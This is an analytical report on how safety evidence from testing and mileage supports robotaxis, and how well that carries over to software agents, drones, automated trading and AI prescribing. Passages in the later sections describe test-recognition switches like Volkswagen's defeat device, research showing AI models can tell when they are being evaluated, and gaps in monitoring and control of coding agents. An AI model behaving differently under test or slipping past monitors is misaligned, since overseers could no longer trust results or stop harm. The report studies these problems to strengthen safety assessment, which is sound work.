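This method doesn't work for snow, because the old record contains no snowy miles to weight. If snow accounts for 10% of the miles in a third city, the prediction includes 0.1 times the rate in snow, which is unknown. That rate has to come from tests on a snowy track and supervised winter driving. Until then, the operator can keep the cars off the road when it snows and still use the old evidence for other days.

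A new city may also differ in ways that nobody recorded as a condition, such as unusual lane markings or police officers who use different hand signals. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities where the amount of rain is within permitted limits but the pattern of rainfall differs. Waymo can respond by allowing fewer miles in the less familiar city.

Much of the evidence from city driving doesn't apply to freeways. Experience with pedestrians at crossings is of little use there, and records of safe stops in city lanes don't show that stopping is safe in fast traffic. Waymo separately reviews whether its staff and incident procedures are ready for such an expansion, but those reviews did not prevent the trouble with closed lanes.

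A new vehicle may run nearly the same software but have cameras in different places, a longer braking distance and new blind spots. Simulated tests of the planner remain useful if engineers correct the simulated braking to match the new vehicle. Old camera recordings are less useful, because they don't show what the new cameras would have recorded. Evidence about the remote assistants mostly still applies.

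After a software update, an engineer would like to repeat only the tests that the change could affect, but Waymo's school-bus fault shows how hard it is to identify those tests. The August 2025 release changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. This altered a feature for making way for buses, which then misjudged cars that were waiting correctly. An engineer who repeated only the prediction tests would probably have missed the fault.

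### Specialists, employees, the public

Companies usually enter a new city in stages. First, specialists sit at the wheel and take over when necessary. Then the cars drive without them, often carrying only employees. Finally, the public can book rides, initially in a small area.

Suppose 20 supervised cars each drive 100 miles a day for 60 days, or 120,000 miles. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would average about 0.45 injury crashes over that distance, so a clean record is very weak evidence that the cars are safe. But if the software misreads a certain type of junction once every 10,000 miles, it will do so about 12 times, and engineers can find the cause. When a supervising specialist brakes early, though, the engineers can't see what the car would have done and have to estimate it in simulation.

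The employee stage is the first real test of the fallback, because nobody on board can move a stuck car. It also tests whether the cars can pick people up in sensible places and whether remote assistants answer in time. But employees are easier passengers than the public, because they know how the car works, report problems, and are unlikely to do what the teenager in Scottsdale did and open a door in moving traffic.

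Some problems appear only when a large fleet operates among the public. Twenty cars could never have produced the queue for remote assistance that formed during San Francisco's power cut. The precaution that caused the queue had worked in smaller outages, which gave Waymo a reason to keep it.

At each stage the company can compare what happens with what it predicted. If the safety case predicts 20 hard stops in 10,000 miles and the cars make 60, something in the case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. For this reason, Waymo monitors new releases more closely during the first weeks. Pedestrians in the new city take part without having agreed to. If companies expose people to extra danger now in order to learn, Koopman and Widen (2024) call this a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*.

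### Is a lower crash rate enough?

Supporters of fast expansion argue from crash statistics that if driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, every month of delay leads to injuries the cars would have prevented. In spring 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving about 17 million miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have three or four additional serious crashes. Koopman and Widen mention a report that popularized an improvement of just 10% as the threshold for putting such cars on the road.

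Koopman's minimum is that driverless cars be safer on average than human drivers, and he adds further conditions. The cars should do nothing for which a human driver could lose their licence, and should break traffic rules only for good reasons. They should avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, even when someone else is to blame. No group of road users should face a substantially higher risk than before. The cars should have no unrepaired defects serious enough for a recall. He also wants companies to follow the industry's safety standards, and he counts it against driverless cars if they draw people away from safer public transport.

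Koopman's main argument is a thought experiment in which all cars in the United States become driverless and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran a red light. Few people would accept this, even though 30,000 fewer people would die. Koopman stresses that he doesn't expect anything like it. The example shows that the total number of deaths isn't the only thing that matters, but not how much weight other things deserve when the differences are small. The real failures partly fit this pattern, since the people most exposed were children at school buses and workers behind freeway cones.

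Koopman and Widen also worry about rare events that the average doesn't yet reflect. Suppose a bad update causes one death per million miles. Waymo's fleet drives nearly 4 million miles a week, so about four people would die if the company took a week to withdraw the update. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so at the same weekly mileage they would take about two years to cause four deaths. This is a strong argument for releasing updates gradually, because if only 5% of the fleet had the update that week, the expected number of deaths would be 0.2.

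Waymo replies that it assesses both averages and conduct in single events. Its twelve criteria support this, since they cover traffic rules, pedestrians and blocked roads. Waymo can answer the complaint that new cars have an unfair advantage over old ones by pointing to the insurance claims, which were also far lower than those for recent human-driven models.

Researchers still disagree about whether a good result in one area can make up for a bad one in another. Koopman treats each condition as a constraint, so a car that fails one is unacceptable however well it does on the rest. Favarò and colleagues describe an overall judgement at Waymo in which no criterion automatically outranks the others and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases. Waymo's approach is more flexible, but outsiders cannot tell when good results have outweighed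 a failure. Koopman's approach depends on where each threshold is set, and his list gives few numbers. A strict threshold on traffic rules, for example, could rule out a car for sometimes stopping in a bus lane, even if it prevents many injuries.

Supporters warn that critics are rejecting a good technology because it isn't perfect. *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* argues that this warning would be fair if robotaxis were already 100 times safer than human drivers, but is a poor excuse when the margin is small and uncertain. Waymo's record on serious crashes falls between these two cases.

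The two sides disagree less in practice than in principle, because an operator can usually restrict its service without stopping it. While its cars were passing school buses in autumn 2025, Waymo could have kept them away from schools at the start and end of the school day. If that had removed 5% of the fleet's miles, it would have led to about one additional serious crash every six months at the 2026 pace.

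## Which features of driving the method depends on

Waymo could have kept its cars away from schools at certain hours because a school has an address and a car is either near it or not. Engineers rarely mention such facts about driving, since they are true of every car. But these facts matter when the same method is applied to a different kind of machine, such as a software agent, an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through computer tools. A general-purpose agent might read a company's e-mail, search the web, edit files, run programs and pay bills in response to one typed request.

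Evidence from tests, logs and mileage is informative under seven conditions. Each condition supports a different step in the argument that a system is safe enough.

| Condition | Step in the argument that needs it |
|---|---|
| Engineers can describe the task and its surroundings in advance | Tests that cover the description also cover the use |
| The available actions are few | Behaviour in tested cases indicates behaviour in untested ones |
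| Harm stays local, and energy limits it | A low failure rate means little total harm |
| Events are slow enough to detect and stop | An alarm comes in time to prevent harm |
| A safe stopping state usually exists | A system that leaves its limits can stop and wait for help |
| Test conditions resemble use | The failure rate in tests predicts the failure rate in use |
| Testing does not change how the system behaves | Good behaviour in tests is evidence of good behaviour elsewhere |

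### Saying what the task is

Engineers can't work out which tests are missing unless someone can state what people will use the system for. For cars, the ISO and SAE taxonomy defines the work of driving in a few lines, and the sample ODD for a city robotaxi has only eight conditions. Both leave gaps, such as the spacing of traffic cones, but an engineer testing the car knows roughly where to begin.

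An agent's user states the task in ordinary language, after the developer has finished testing. "Sort out the supplier invoices" could mean filing them, paying them or disputing one that looks wrong. A robotaxi only has to reach the destination its passenger chooses, but an agent often has to work out what its user wants. The agent's surroundings can include any web page, document or program it opens while working.

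Narrower agents have tasks that are much easier to describe. If a company restricts an agent to filing invoices from 40 known suppliers, its engineers can describe the task about as well as they could describe driving in a small town.

### Three controls and a hundred tools

A car acts by combining steering, braking and acceleration, whereas a software agent chooses among tools. If an agent has 100 tools and picks one at each step, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible sequences of five steps. Testing them all at one per second would take about 317 years. This count leaves out what the agent enters into each tool. A payment tool needs a payee and an amount, and a tool that runs commands accepts any text. If each tool had just ten possible inputs, there would be 1,000 choices at each step and 10¹⁵ five-step sequences.

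A large number of possible action sequences does not by itself mean that their outcomes differ widely. If the car's steering is divided into 20 positions and its braking and acceleration into another 20, there are 400 combinations at each step and about ten trillion sequences of five steps. That is a thousand times as many as the agent can produce with five calls to its 100 tools, but nearly all of them take the car to nearly the same place. If each step lasts a fifth of a second, the five steps take one second. On a dry road, the tyres can accelerate the car at roughly 8 m/s² in any direction, so in one second no sequence can move it more than about ½ × 8 × 1² = 4 m from where it would have been at constant velocity.

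A tester can check a few steering angles and assume that the angles between them have intermediate effects. Wordyard (2007), a post about an essay on military software by the computer scientist David Parnas, explains this with the volume knob on a radio. You can infer what an analogue system does between two settings from what it does at each, but this may not work for a digital system, because it jumps between a vast number of separate states.

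Cars are only partly analogue in this sense. Software decides when to brake, and a small change in a camera image can reverse that decision, so engineers still need to test thousands of scenarios. But once the software has decided, similar actions have similar physical effects. With a software agent, small differences can greatly change both the decision and its effect. For example, a command to delete the folder "invoices-old" differs by four characters from one that deletes "invoices".

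Most of the ten billion sequences are senseless. A tester who leaves them out because a competent agent would never choose them is assuming that the agent is competent, which is what the tests are meant to establish.

### How bad one failure can be

If a system completes 1,000 trial runs without harm, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This result bounds how often harm occurs but not how bad it is. If the worst an invoice agent can do in one run is pay €100 to the wrong supplier, the expected loss is at most €0.30 a run. If the agent can empty an account that holds €10 million, the same record is compatible with an expected loss of €30,000 a run.

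Much of the limit on how severe a car crash can be comes from physics. A car carries limited energy and can hit only what is in its path, so a crash can kill several people, but only those nearby.

Some harm from cars does spread further. Koopman and Widen list 74 incidents in which the San Francisco Fire Department reported that robotaxis had got in its way. They also describe a mass stranding attributed to a mobile network overloaded by people at a concert on another street. Energy doesn't limit this kind of harm, since the stranded cars were stationary. A faulty update can also put the same mistake into every car in a fleet.

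An agent's actions have no such physical limit. The agent can send a confidential file to 10,000 people almost as easily as to one, and a stolen password works from anywhere. The limit has to come from the account balance, the permissions or the other people involved, and it changes with every account the user connects.

### How fast things happen

An alarm is useful only if a person or a system can act on it before harm occurs. A car driving in a city can stop within seconds, which is soon enough for many hazards but not all.

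In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examine agents that write code inside an AI company, which is a composite based on public documents. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The definition includes time because a control that works can still be applied too late.

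One reported gap is that monitoring can lag 30 minutes behind the agent. In that time, an agent would take 1,800 actions at one a second, or 180 at one every ten seconds. By then it may have changed code that other programs already use. A car could not drive safely with 30 minutes between checks of its surroundings.

### Somewhere to stop

The fallback assumes that stopping is usually better than continuing. This is mostly true for cars, though a stopped car can, for example, block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen think that stopping can be complex, but that it is even harder for a car to recognise that it has exceeded its limits.

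Stopping a software agent can leave problems behind, though it seems easier than stopping a car because an agent has no momentum and nobody can drive into the back of it. If an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one, for example, it might delete each old record just before it writes the new one. If someone halts it between those two steps, that record is in neither database. Stopping the agent also doesn't stop what it has already started, such as a program running on another computer or 500 e-mails scheduled for the morning.

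Engineers can design some tasks so that the agent can stop at any point, for instance by having it copy everything first and delete nothing until a person has checked the copy. But they have to do this separately for each task, whereas a car's brakes work the same way whatever the purpose of the trip.

### Tests that resemble use

A failure rate measured in tests carries over to real use only if test conditions are similar to real ones, or if engineers know how they differ and can correct for it. Cars meet this condition fairly well. Brakes work much the same on a test track as on a street, and before a launch the cars drive the streets they will serve, with specialists at the wheel. The mileage record is even stronger evidence because it comes from real use.

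OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts prepared. They found that current techniques for testing AI often fail to predict how it will perform in the real world, for example when the test environment differs materially from real-world conditions.

The error can be large. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of tasks in tidy mailboxes and 20% in messy ones. If 95% of the test mailboxes are tidy, the measured failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. If half of the users' mailboxes are messy, the failure rate in use is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%, more than five times as high.

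Engineers can correct for this as they can correct a crash rate for a rainier city, by splitting the results and reweighting them. But weather services have decades of rain records, while the mix of tasks people give an agent changes whenever users find a new use for it. A new kind of task has no test results to reweight, just as a car never tested in snow has no results for snow.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

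The last condition, that testing does not change how the system behaves, can fail in an ordinary car. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned on full emissions controls only during official tests, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies.

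Regulators measured emissions while the car ran on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the pattern was public and always the same, software could detect it. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reverse-engineered the engine software to find out how it did this.

When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within a certain range. They usually were, and the software then treated the car as being under test. It compared the distance the car had covered over time with up to ten stored profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. Once the car no longer fit any profile, the software treated it as being on the road and changed how the engine ran. Three of the profiles also included a steering check, because a car on rollers doesn't need to turn.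 If the steering wheel was more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second, the software ruled those profiles out.

Volkswagen's software only had to avoid mistaking a test for an ordinary drive. If it mistook a quiet drive for a test, the only result was a clean drive. Being able to tolerate that error makes such a switch easier to build. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the engine software, covering eight years, and found a potential switch of this kind in 406. They also found a simpler one, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X.

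Repeating the test would never have revealed the switch. Suppose a system always recognises a test and behaves perfectly during it, but fails once in 100 runs in real use. After 10,000 clean tests, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 0.03%, when it is actually 1%. Another million tests would lower that bound and move it further from the true rate. Measuring the system in use can reveal the difference. Fiat Chrysler came under investigation in Europe after its cars emitted far more pollution on the road than in the official tests.

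Driving software could contain a similar switch, but the switch would not improve the crash record, because that record comes from the streets where the cars operate.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the most capable AI models can often tell, when asked, whether they are being evaluated. This doesn't establish that they will behave differently during an evaluation, but it removes one reason for assuming that they will behave the same.

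Investigators could find Volkswagen's switch in the code because someone had written it. A trained model could come to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it, and this would be harder to detect because engineers would have no line of code to look for. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). The model had so often referred to being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable, and more tests of the same kind would not have solved that problem.

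### Safety in use and safety in general

All seven conditions concern a system in a particular use. Safety engineers have traditionally worked this way, and *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls it downstream safety. Developers of frontier models mostly assess what a model can do in general, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human control. The paper calls this upstream safety.

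Their example of why the use matters is a humanoid robot, whose safety can't be judged without knowing where it will work. In a care home, it has to limit how hard it touches frail people, who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while in some tests of AI models, users get past the safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues say these test results look very far from acceptable, but that even this judgement depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out.

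Engineers sometimes analyse a component before they know how it will be used. One of the researchers advised on an electric motor that car designers could fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone, or in other arrangements. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose agent has far more possible uses than a motor.

McDermid and colleagues think the two approaches could be linked in several ways. General tests could identify typical ways a model goes wrong, and engineers could then ask what each would do in their own product. For example, AI often does worse on data unlike its training data. For a car trained in France and sold in Germany, engineers would ask whether Germany has road signs that France doesn't, whether the shared signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car detects them from as far away.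 The researchers call this idea speculative and want more research on it.

Another proposal is to build the safety case in modules, so that an argument about the general model supports an argument about the system that uses it. Regulators could divide the work in a similar way. For instance, a maritime authority would judge an AI that plans ships' voyages, and a national AI regulator would advise the authority on the underlying model.

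These proposals fit best when a company adapts a general model to one purpose, because someone then knows the use, can describe it and is responsible for it. When people use a general model directly, no engineer has this role, and McDermid and colleagues would leave those uses to the national AI regulators. A general-purpose agent is mostly in this position. The regulator would have to judge it without the fixed context that downstream engineers consider essential.

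The researchers also repeat a warning from traditional engineering that safeguards can fail together. If one AI model checks another and both learned from the same data, they are likely to miss similar problems. A runtime monitor that relies on the driving software's own perception has the same weakness.

### Roads are an open world too

The contrast so far may favor cars too much. Roads are full of things that no engineer listed in advance, and safety researchers have long regarded this as the central difficulty of driverless cars, often calling it the long-tail challenge. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces it to the rarity of dangerous events and the many ways driving environments vary at once.

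In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares training data with a record of a million lottery tickets. The record probably contains no grand prize, although grand prizes exist and matter most. Severe crashes are rare in the same way, and many of the situations behind them are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and then go on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all in the training data, but a car trained on it may still be unable to tell these two situations apart.

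Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Together they occur once in 10,000 miles. In a million miles of testing, a company would encounter about 100 rare events, nearly all of different kinds. If its engineers fixed how the car handles every one, 99% of the risk from rare events would remain. Koopman adds that retraining doesn't always fix a fault, and doubts that anyone will solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

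*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on an online forum, argues that a mathematical proof could do better than testing, within limits. It relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. A car that follows these rules should not cause a crash if its sensors work and other road users behave lawfully. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich replied that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because the car would need a perfect measure of its own uncertainty about things it has never encountered. The post's author agreed about the general case but defended the narrower claim, and added "modulo assumptions" to the title. Dietterich suggested measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce the assumptions, which seems a good standard for a safety case as well.

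The objection is right about two of the conditions. Nobody can fully describe the road in advance, and no set of tests fully resembles it, so on these points cars and agents differ only in degree. The blocked fire engines and stranded fleets also weaken the claims that a car can safely stop and that the harm it causes stays local.

It weakens the conditions on actions and speed much less. A car can respond to any object on the road, however strange, only by steering, braking or accelerating, and slowing down is usually a sensible start. This may help explain how Waymo's cars had about 95% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark while they kept meeting situations nobody had foreseen. A software agent has no equally general response. For example, making a payment more slowly doesn't reduce the harm if it goes to the wrong supplier.

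Koopman thinks robotaxis aren't currently viable for general use without remote human assistants, except within very narrow limits. A software agent can also ask its user for help. But Koopman sees that machine learning in cars tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, when it most needs to ask, and agents share this weakness.

### What software does better

A second, opposite objection is that software is in some respects easier to control than a car. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson suggest that giving an AI a body may make it much harder to undo its actions, confine it or shut it off. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* contrasts a mistake in a text with a robot pouring boiling water on a child's hand, which nobody can undo.

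Permissions are probably the greatest advantage software agents have. An operating system can block access to a file without interpreting its contents, much as route-planning software can keep a car off a motorway without recognising one. If a company reduces an agent's tools from 100 to ten, the number of possible five-step sequences falls from ten billion to 100,000. A bank can cap payments at €100 a day, which limits the harm more exactly than physics limits the harm from a crash. But a single tool that runs any command can remove most of these limits. A rule such as "send nothing confidential" is also much harder to enforce, because software has to interpret each message to apply it, just as a car has to recognise cones.

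A software agent can also wait for approval before it acts. It can hold a payment overnight until someone approves it, whereas a car that paused for a minute before each decision would be useless and dangerous. Waiting largely removes the problem of speed for the actions that matter most, as long as there are few enough of them for a person to review properly.

Restoring a saved state can be better than a safe stop. If an agent damages a database, an engineer can restore the previous night's copy, whereas a car can't return to the moment before a crash. But restoring the database doesn't undo the agent's effects on people and computers outside the company's control, such as a sent e-mail or a leaked password.

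Resets also make repeated testing fast. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs. If each run takes five minutes and 500 computers work in parallel, the testing takes half an hour, and every run can start from exactly the same files. The same number of runs on a test track would take months. An agent's logs can also be more complete than a car's, because they can contain every tool call exactly as the agent issued it, while a car's log can omit a school bus's stop arm that the software never detected.

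These advantages reduce the difficulties with the number of actions, the size of the harm, the speed of events and the lack of a safe stop, but they help much less with the other conditions. A complete log does not record what the user meant by "sort out", and running the agent 3,000 times in an artificial mailbox does not make that mailbox more like a real one. If the agent recognises the artificial mailbox as a test, all 3,000 results may be misleading.

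Companies also have to use the advantages. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs) in some detail, but don't name who writes the rules that these controls enforce. Reviewers check each code change separately, so many small relaxations could add up without anyone noticing. The documents also name someone who can widen an agent's deployment but nobody who can narrow it, though the companies may well have such a person without saying so publicly. Waymo says publicly that its Field Safety Committee does this job for its cars.

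## Drones, automated trading and AI prescribing

Drones, trading programs and prescribing software already operate under versions of the method used for self-driving cars. Their tasks are much narrower than a general-purpose agent's, but each lacks some of a car's physical limits. Drones aren't confined to roads. A trading program can complete thousands of trades in the 3.5 seconds a city car needs to stop. Harm from a bad prescription may appear weeks later, without a crash that a recorder could detect.

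| | Drones | Automated trading | AI prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limit | Mapped zones and a maximum height | Caps on price, order size and capital | A short list of drugs; excluded patients |
| Record | Position broadcasts, flight logs | Every order and trade, with times | Photos, answers, prescriptions, physicians' reviews |
| Stop | Hover, land or fly back | Block new orders; halt the market | Refer the patient to a physician |
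| Evidence | Reports of drones in closed airspace | Tests before release, losses afterwards | Agreement with physicians, patient outcomes |

### No-fly zones that became warnings

A camera drone finds its position by satellite, and its firmware, the software built into the aircraft, can compare that position with a stored map of restricted airspace. The same polygon check keeps a robotaxi inside its service area, except that the drone's version also includes height. The firmware can keep the motors from starting inside a closed zone and make an approaching drone hover at the edge. A drone flying at 15 m/s needs about 30 m to stop if it responds and slows down like the city car, so the firmware has to start braking before the drone reaches the boundary.

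The Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced geofencing voluntarily in 2013, when there were few formal rules for drones. It covered airports, power plants, government buildings such as the White House, and temporary restrictions around emergencies like wildfires, according to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*. On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its own map in the United States with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned the no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones". The app now warns the pilot, who can dismiss the warning and fly on.

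DJI (2025) justified the change on the principle that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight. The company also argued that aviation authorities now publish their own zones and can enforce them more easily thanks to Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position, along with the location of the pilot or the take-off point. DJI's policy chief said this gave authorities "the tools needed to enforce existing rules", according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas*. Until somebody unlocks the drone, a blocking geofence stops even a fire brigade or a surveyor with permission to fly.

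European law doesn't require blocking either. EU countries publish digital maps of their restricted zones, and new drones in the main consumer classes above 250 g must have a "geo-awareness" function. The operator must be able to load the zones into it, and it must warn the pilot if a breach is likely or if the position signal is too poor for the function to work. DJI had already switched to this approach in Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024.

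PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) noted that critics objected to the timing, since drones were getting in the way of aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) cited a DJI drone's collision with a Super Scooper firefighting plane as a reason to doubt that pilots follow the rules. But the collision happened on 9 January, four days before the American change, so it shows that the old system didn't prevent every such flight and isn't evidence of the new system's effects.

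The better argument against the change is that the old geofence prevented honest mistakes by stopping people who didn't know there was a rule. It did less against determined offenders, who could fly another make of drone. Remote ID helps the police find a pilot if they have a receiver nearby, and the risk of being found may deter people, but only if they know they are breaking the rules.

It is unclear how many honest mistakes the system stopped, and DJI's announcement gives no figure. Reports of drone sightings near aircraft don't answer the question, because crews can rarely tell who made a drone they glimpse. Europe's staggered change would allow a better test. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg switched in June 2024 and the last EU countries in January 2025, so researchers could compare illegal entries per flight in countries that had switched with those in countries that hadn't.

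Keeping a drone out of the airspace planes use does much more to reduce the danger of a collision than limiting its speed, because most of the closing speed comes from the plane. A 1 kg drone at 15 m/s has about 112 joules of kinetic energy, a two-thousandth of the city car's. If it meets a plane flying towards it at 60 m/s, they close at 75 m/s, and the energy relevant to the impact is 25 times as high. Stopping is also less stable for a drone than for a car, because hovering drains the battery. DJI's drones can fly back automatically when the battery is critically low or the connection fails.

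### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

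The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in this program, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the code, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still stopped when it should.

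Seven years later Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. The staged installation didn't expose the mistake, presumably because customers' orders with the flag only began to arrive when the exchange's programme started on 1 August.

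Seven servers processed those orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the server bought 500 and kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the program sending the orders.

The program turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, and the eventual loss averaged about $170,000 a second. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

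Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

While the program was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse. Restoring the previous version is a common response to a bad update, but here that version contained the fault, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when its engineers should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

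Even disconnecting the trading system didn't bring Knight to a safe state. A stopped car has no kinetic energy, but Knight still held unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion and had sold another $3.15 billion's worth that it didn't own. It could still lose money on both as prices moved.

### A limit of $2 million

The SEC already required brokers to have limits that would have cut this short. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker to block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they are duplicates. It has to check for these mistakes in each order and across orders placed over a short period.

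A capital limit can cap the harm from one failure of a trading program, roughly as mass and speed do for a car. Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where the unwanted shares piled up. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second. If the limit had blocked further orders at that point, and Knight had lost the same proportion of the money at stake, the loss would have been about $140,000.

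But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, didn't show the limits next to them and sent no alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the large positions when the market opened, but the account collected shares from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

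Other kinds of limit would have missed the fault even if they had worked as designed. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would have let nearly all the orders through. Knight had a price limit, but it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had. A check that compared the shares customers had ordered with the shares the program was buying would have caught the fault, and the SEC criticised Knight for not having one.

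If a broker sets a capital limit too low, it blocks ordinary business on a busy day, and staff come under pressure to raise it. The limit also has to cover orders the firm has sent but the exchange hasn't yet filled. Suppose a firm has a limit of $2 million, holds $1.9 million in shares and has $5 million in open orders. The firm passes a check that counts only its shares, but a second later it may hold $6.9 million.

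American exchanges have market-wide halts because no firm's own limits can cover what happens when many firms sell at once. Under the thresholds in force since 2013, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the day. At 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening, much as it does when a car waits for remote assistance.

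A halt of this kind would not have stopped Knight's program, which was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so its effects on the index would largely have cancelled out. Separate price bands pause trading in a single stock after a sharp move, and might have paused trading in some of the 37 stocks. But the bands follow the average price over the previous five minutes, so steady buying or selling can move a price a long way without taking it outside them.

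Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks was trading on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but did not consider what else might send wrong orders.

### Acne treatment in Utah

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer health questions and upload photos of their face, and the AI selects a treatment. Prices start at $4.99 a month, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The state has waived some of its licensing rules for the pilot.

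The operating limit is a list of low-risk drugs that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The system may not prescribe oral drugs. It must also refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Software can enforce the drug list as easily as a map, because a drug is either on the list or not. The exclusions are harder to enforce, like the rule about roadworks. Checking for pregnancy relies on what the patient knows and reports, and checking for severity relies on photos. If the AI itself rates the photos and underestimates a severe case, it can both miss the exclusion and choose the wrong treatment. The list still limits the damage, since a patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream can stop using it. The more serious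 risk is probably that the AI mistakes another disease for acne and delays proper treatment.

Referral is a better fallback than most in this report because acne can nearly always wait a day, and patients can ask for a free video consultation with a physician at any hour. The company must report a severe reaction or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and after either, every prescription again needs a physician's approval.

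Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, a physician reviews a weekly sample. Accounts differ on whether the second stage ends with the 500th patient or covers another 500. The state's own description is stricter in requiring two physicians in the first stage and, before the company can apply to move on, at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, with no missed exclusions. But it is looser about the last stage, where it mentions monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions.

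In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) complained about earlier pilots of this design, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". One of them, run by the company Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for that pilot's immediate suspension, partly because the state had not consulted the board. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals, and its members took part in developing Nolla's pilot. A law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal approval, which Utah cannot waive.

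### What 100 clean cases can rule out

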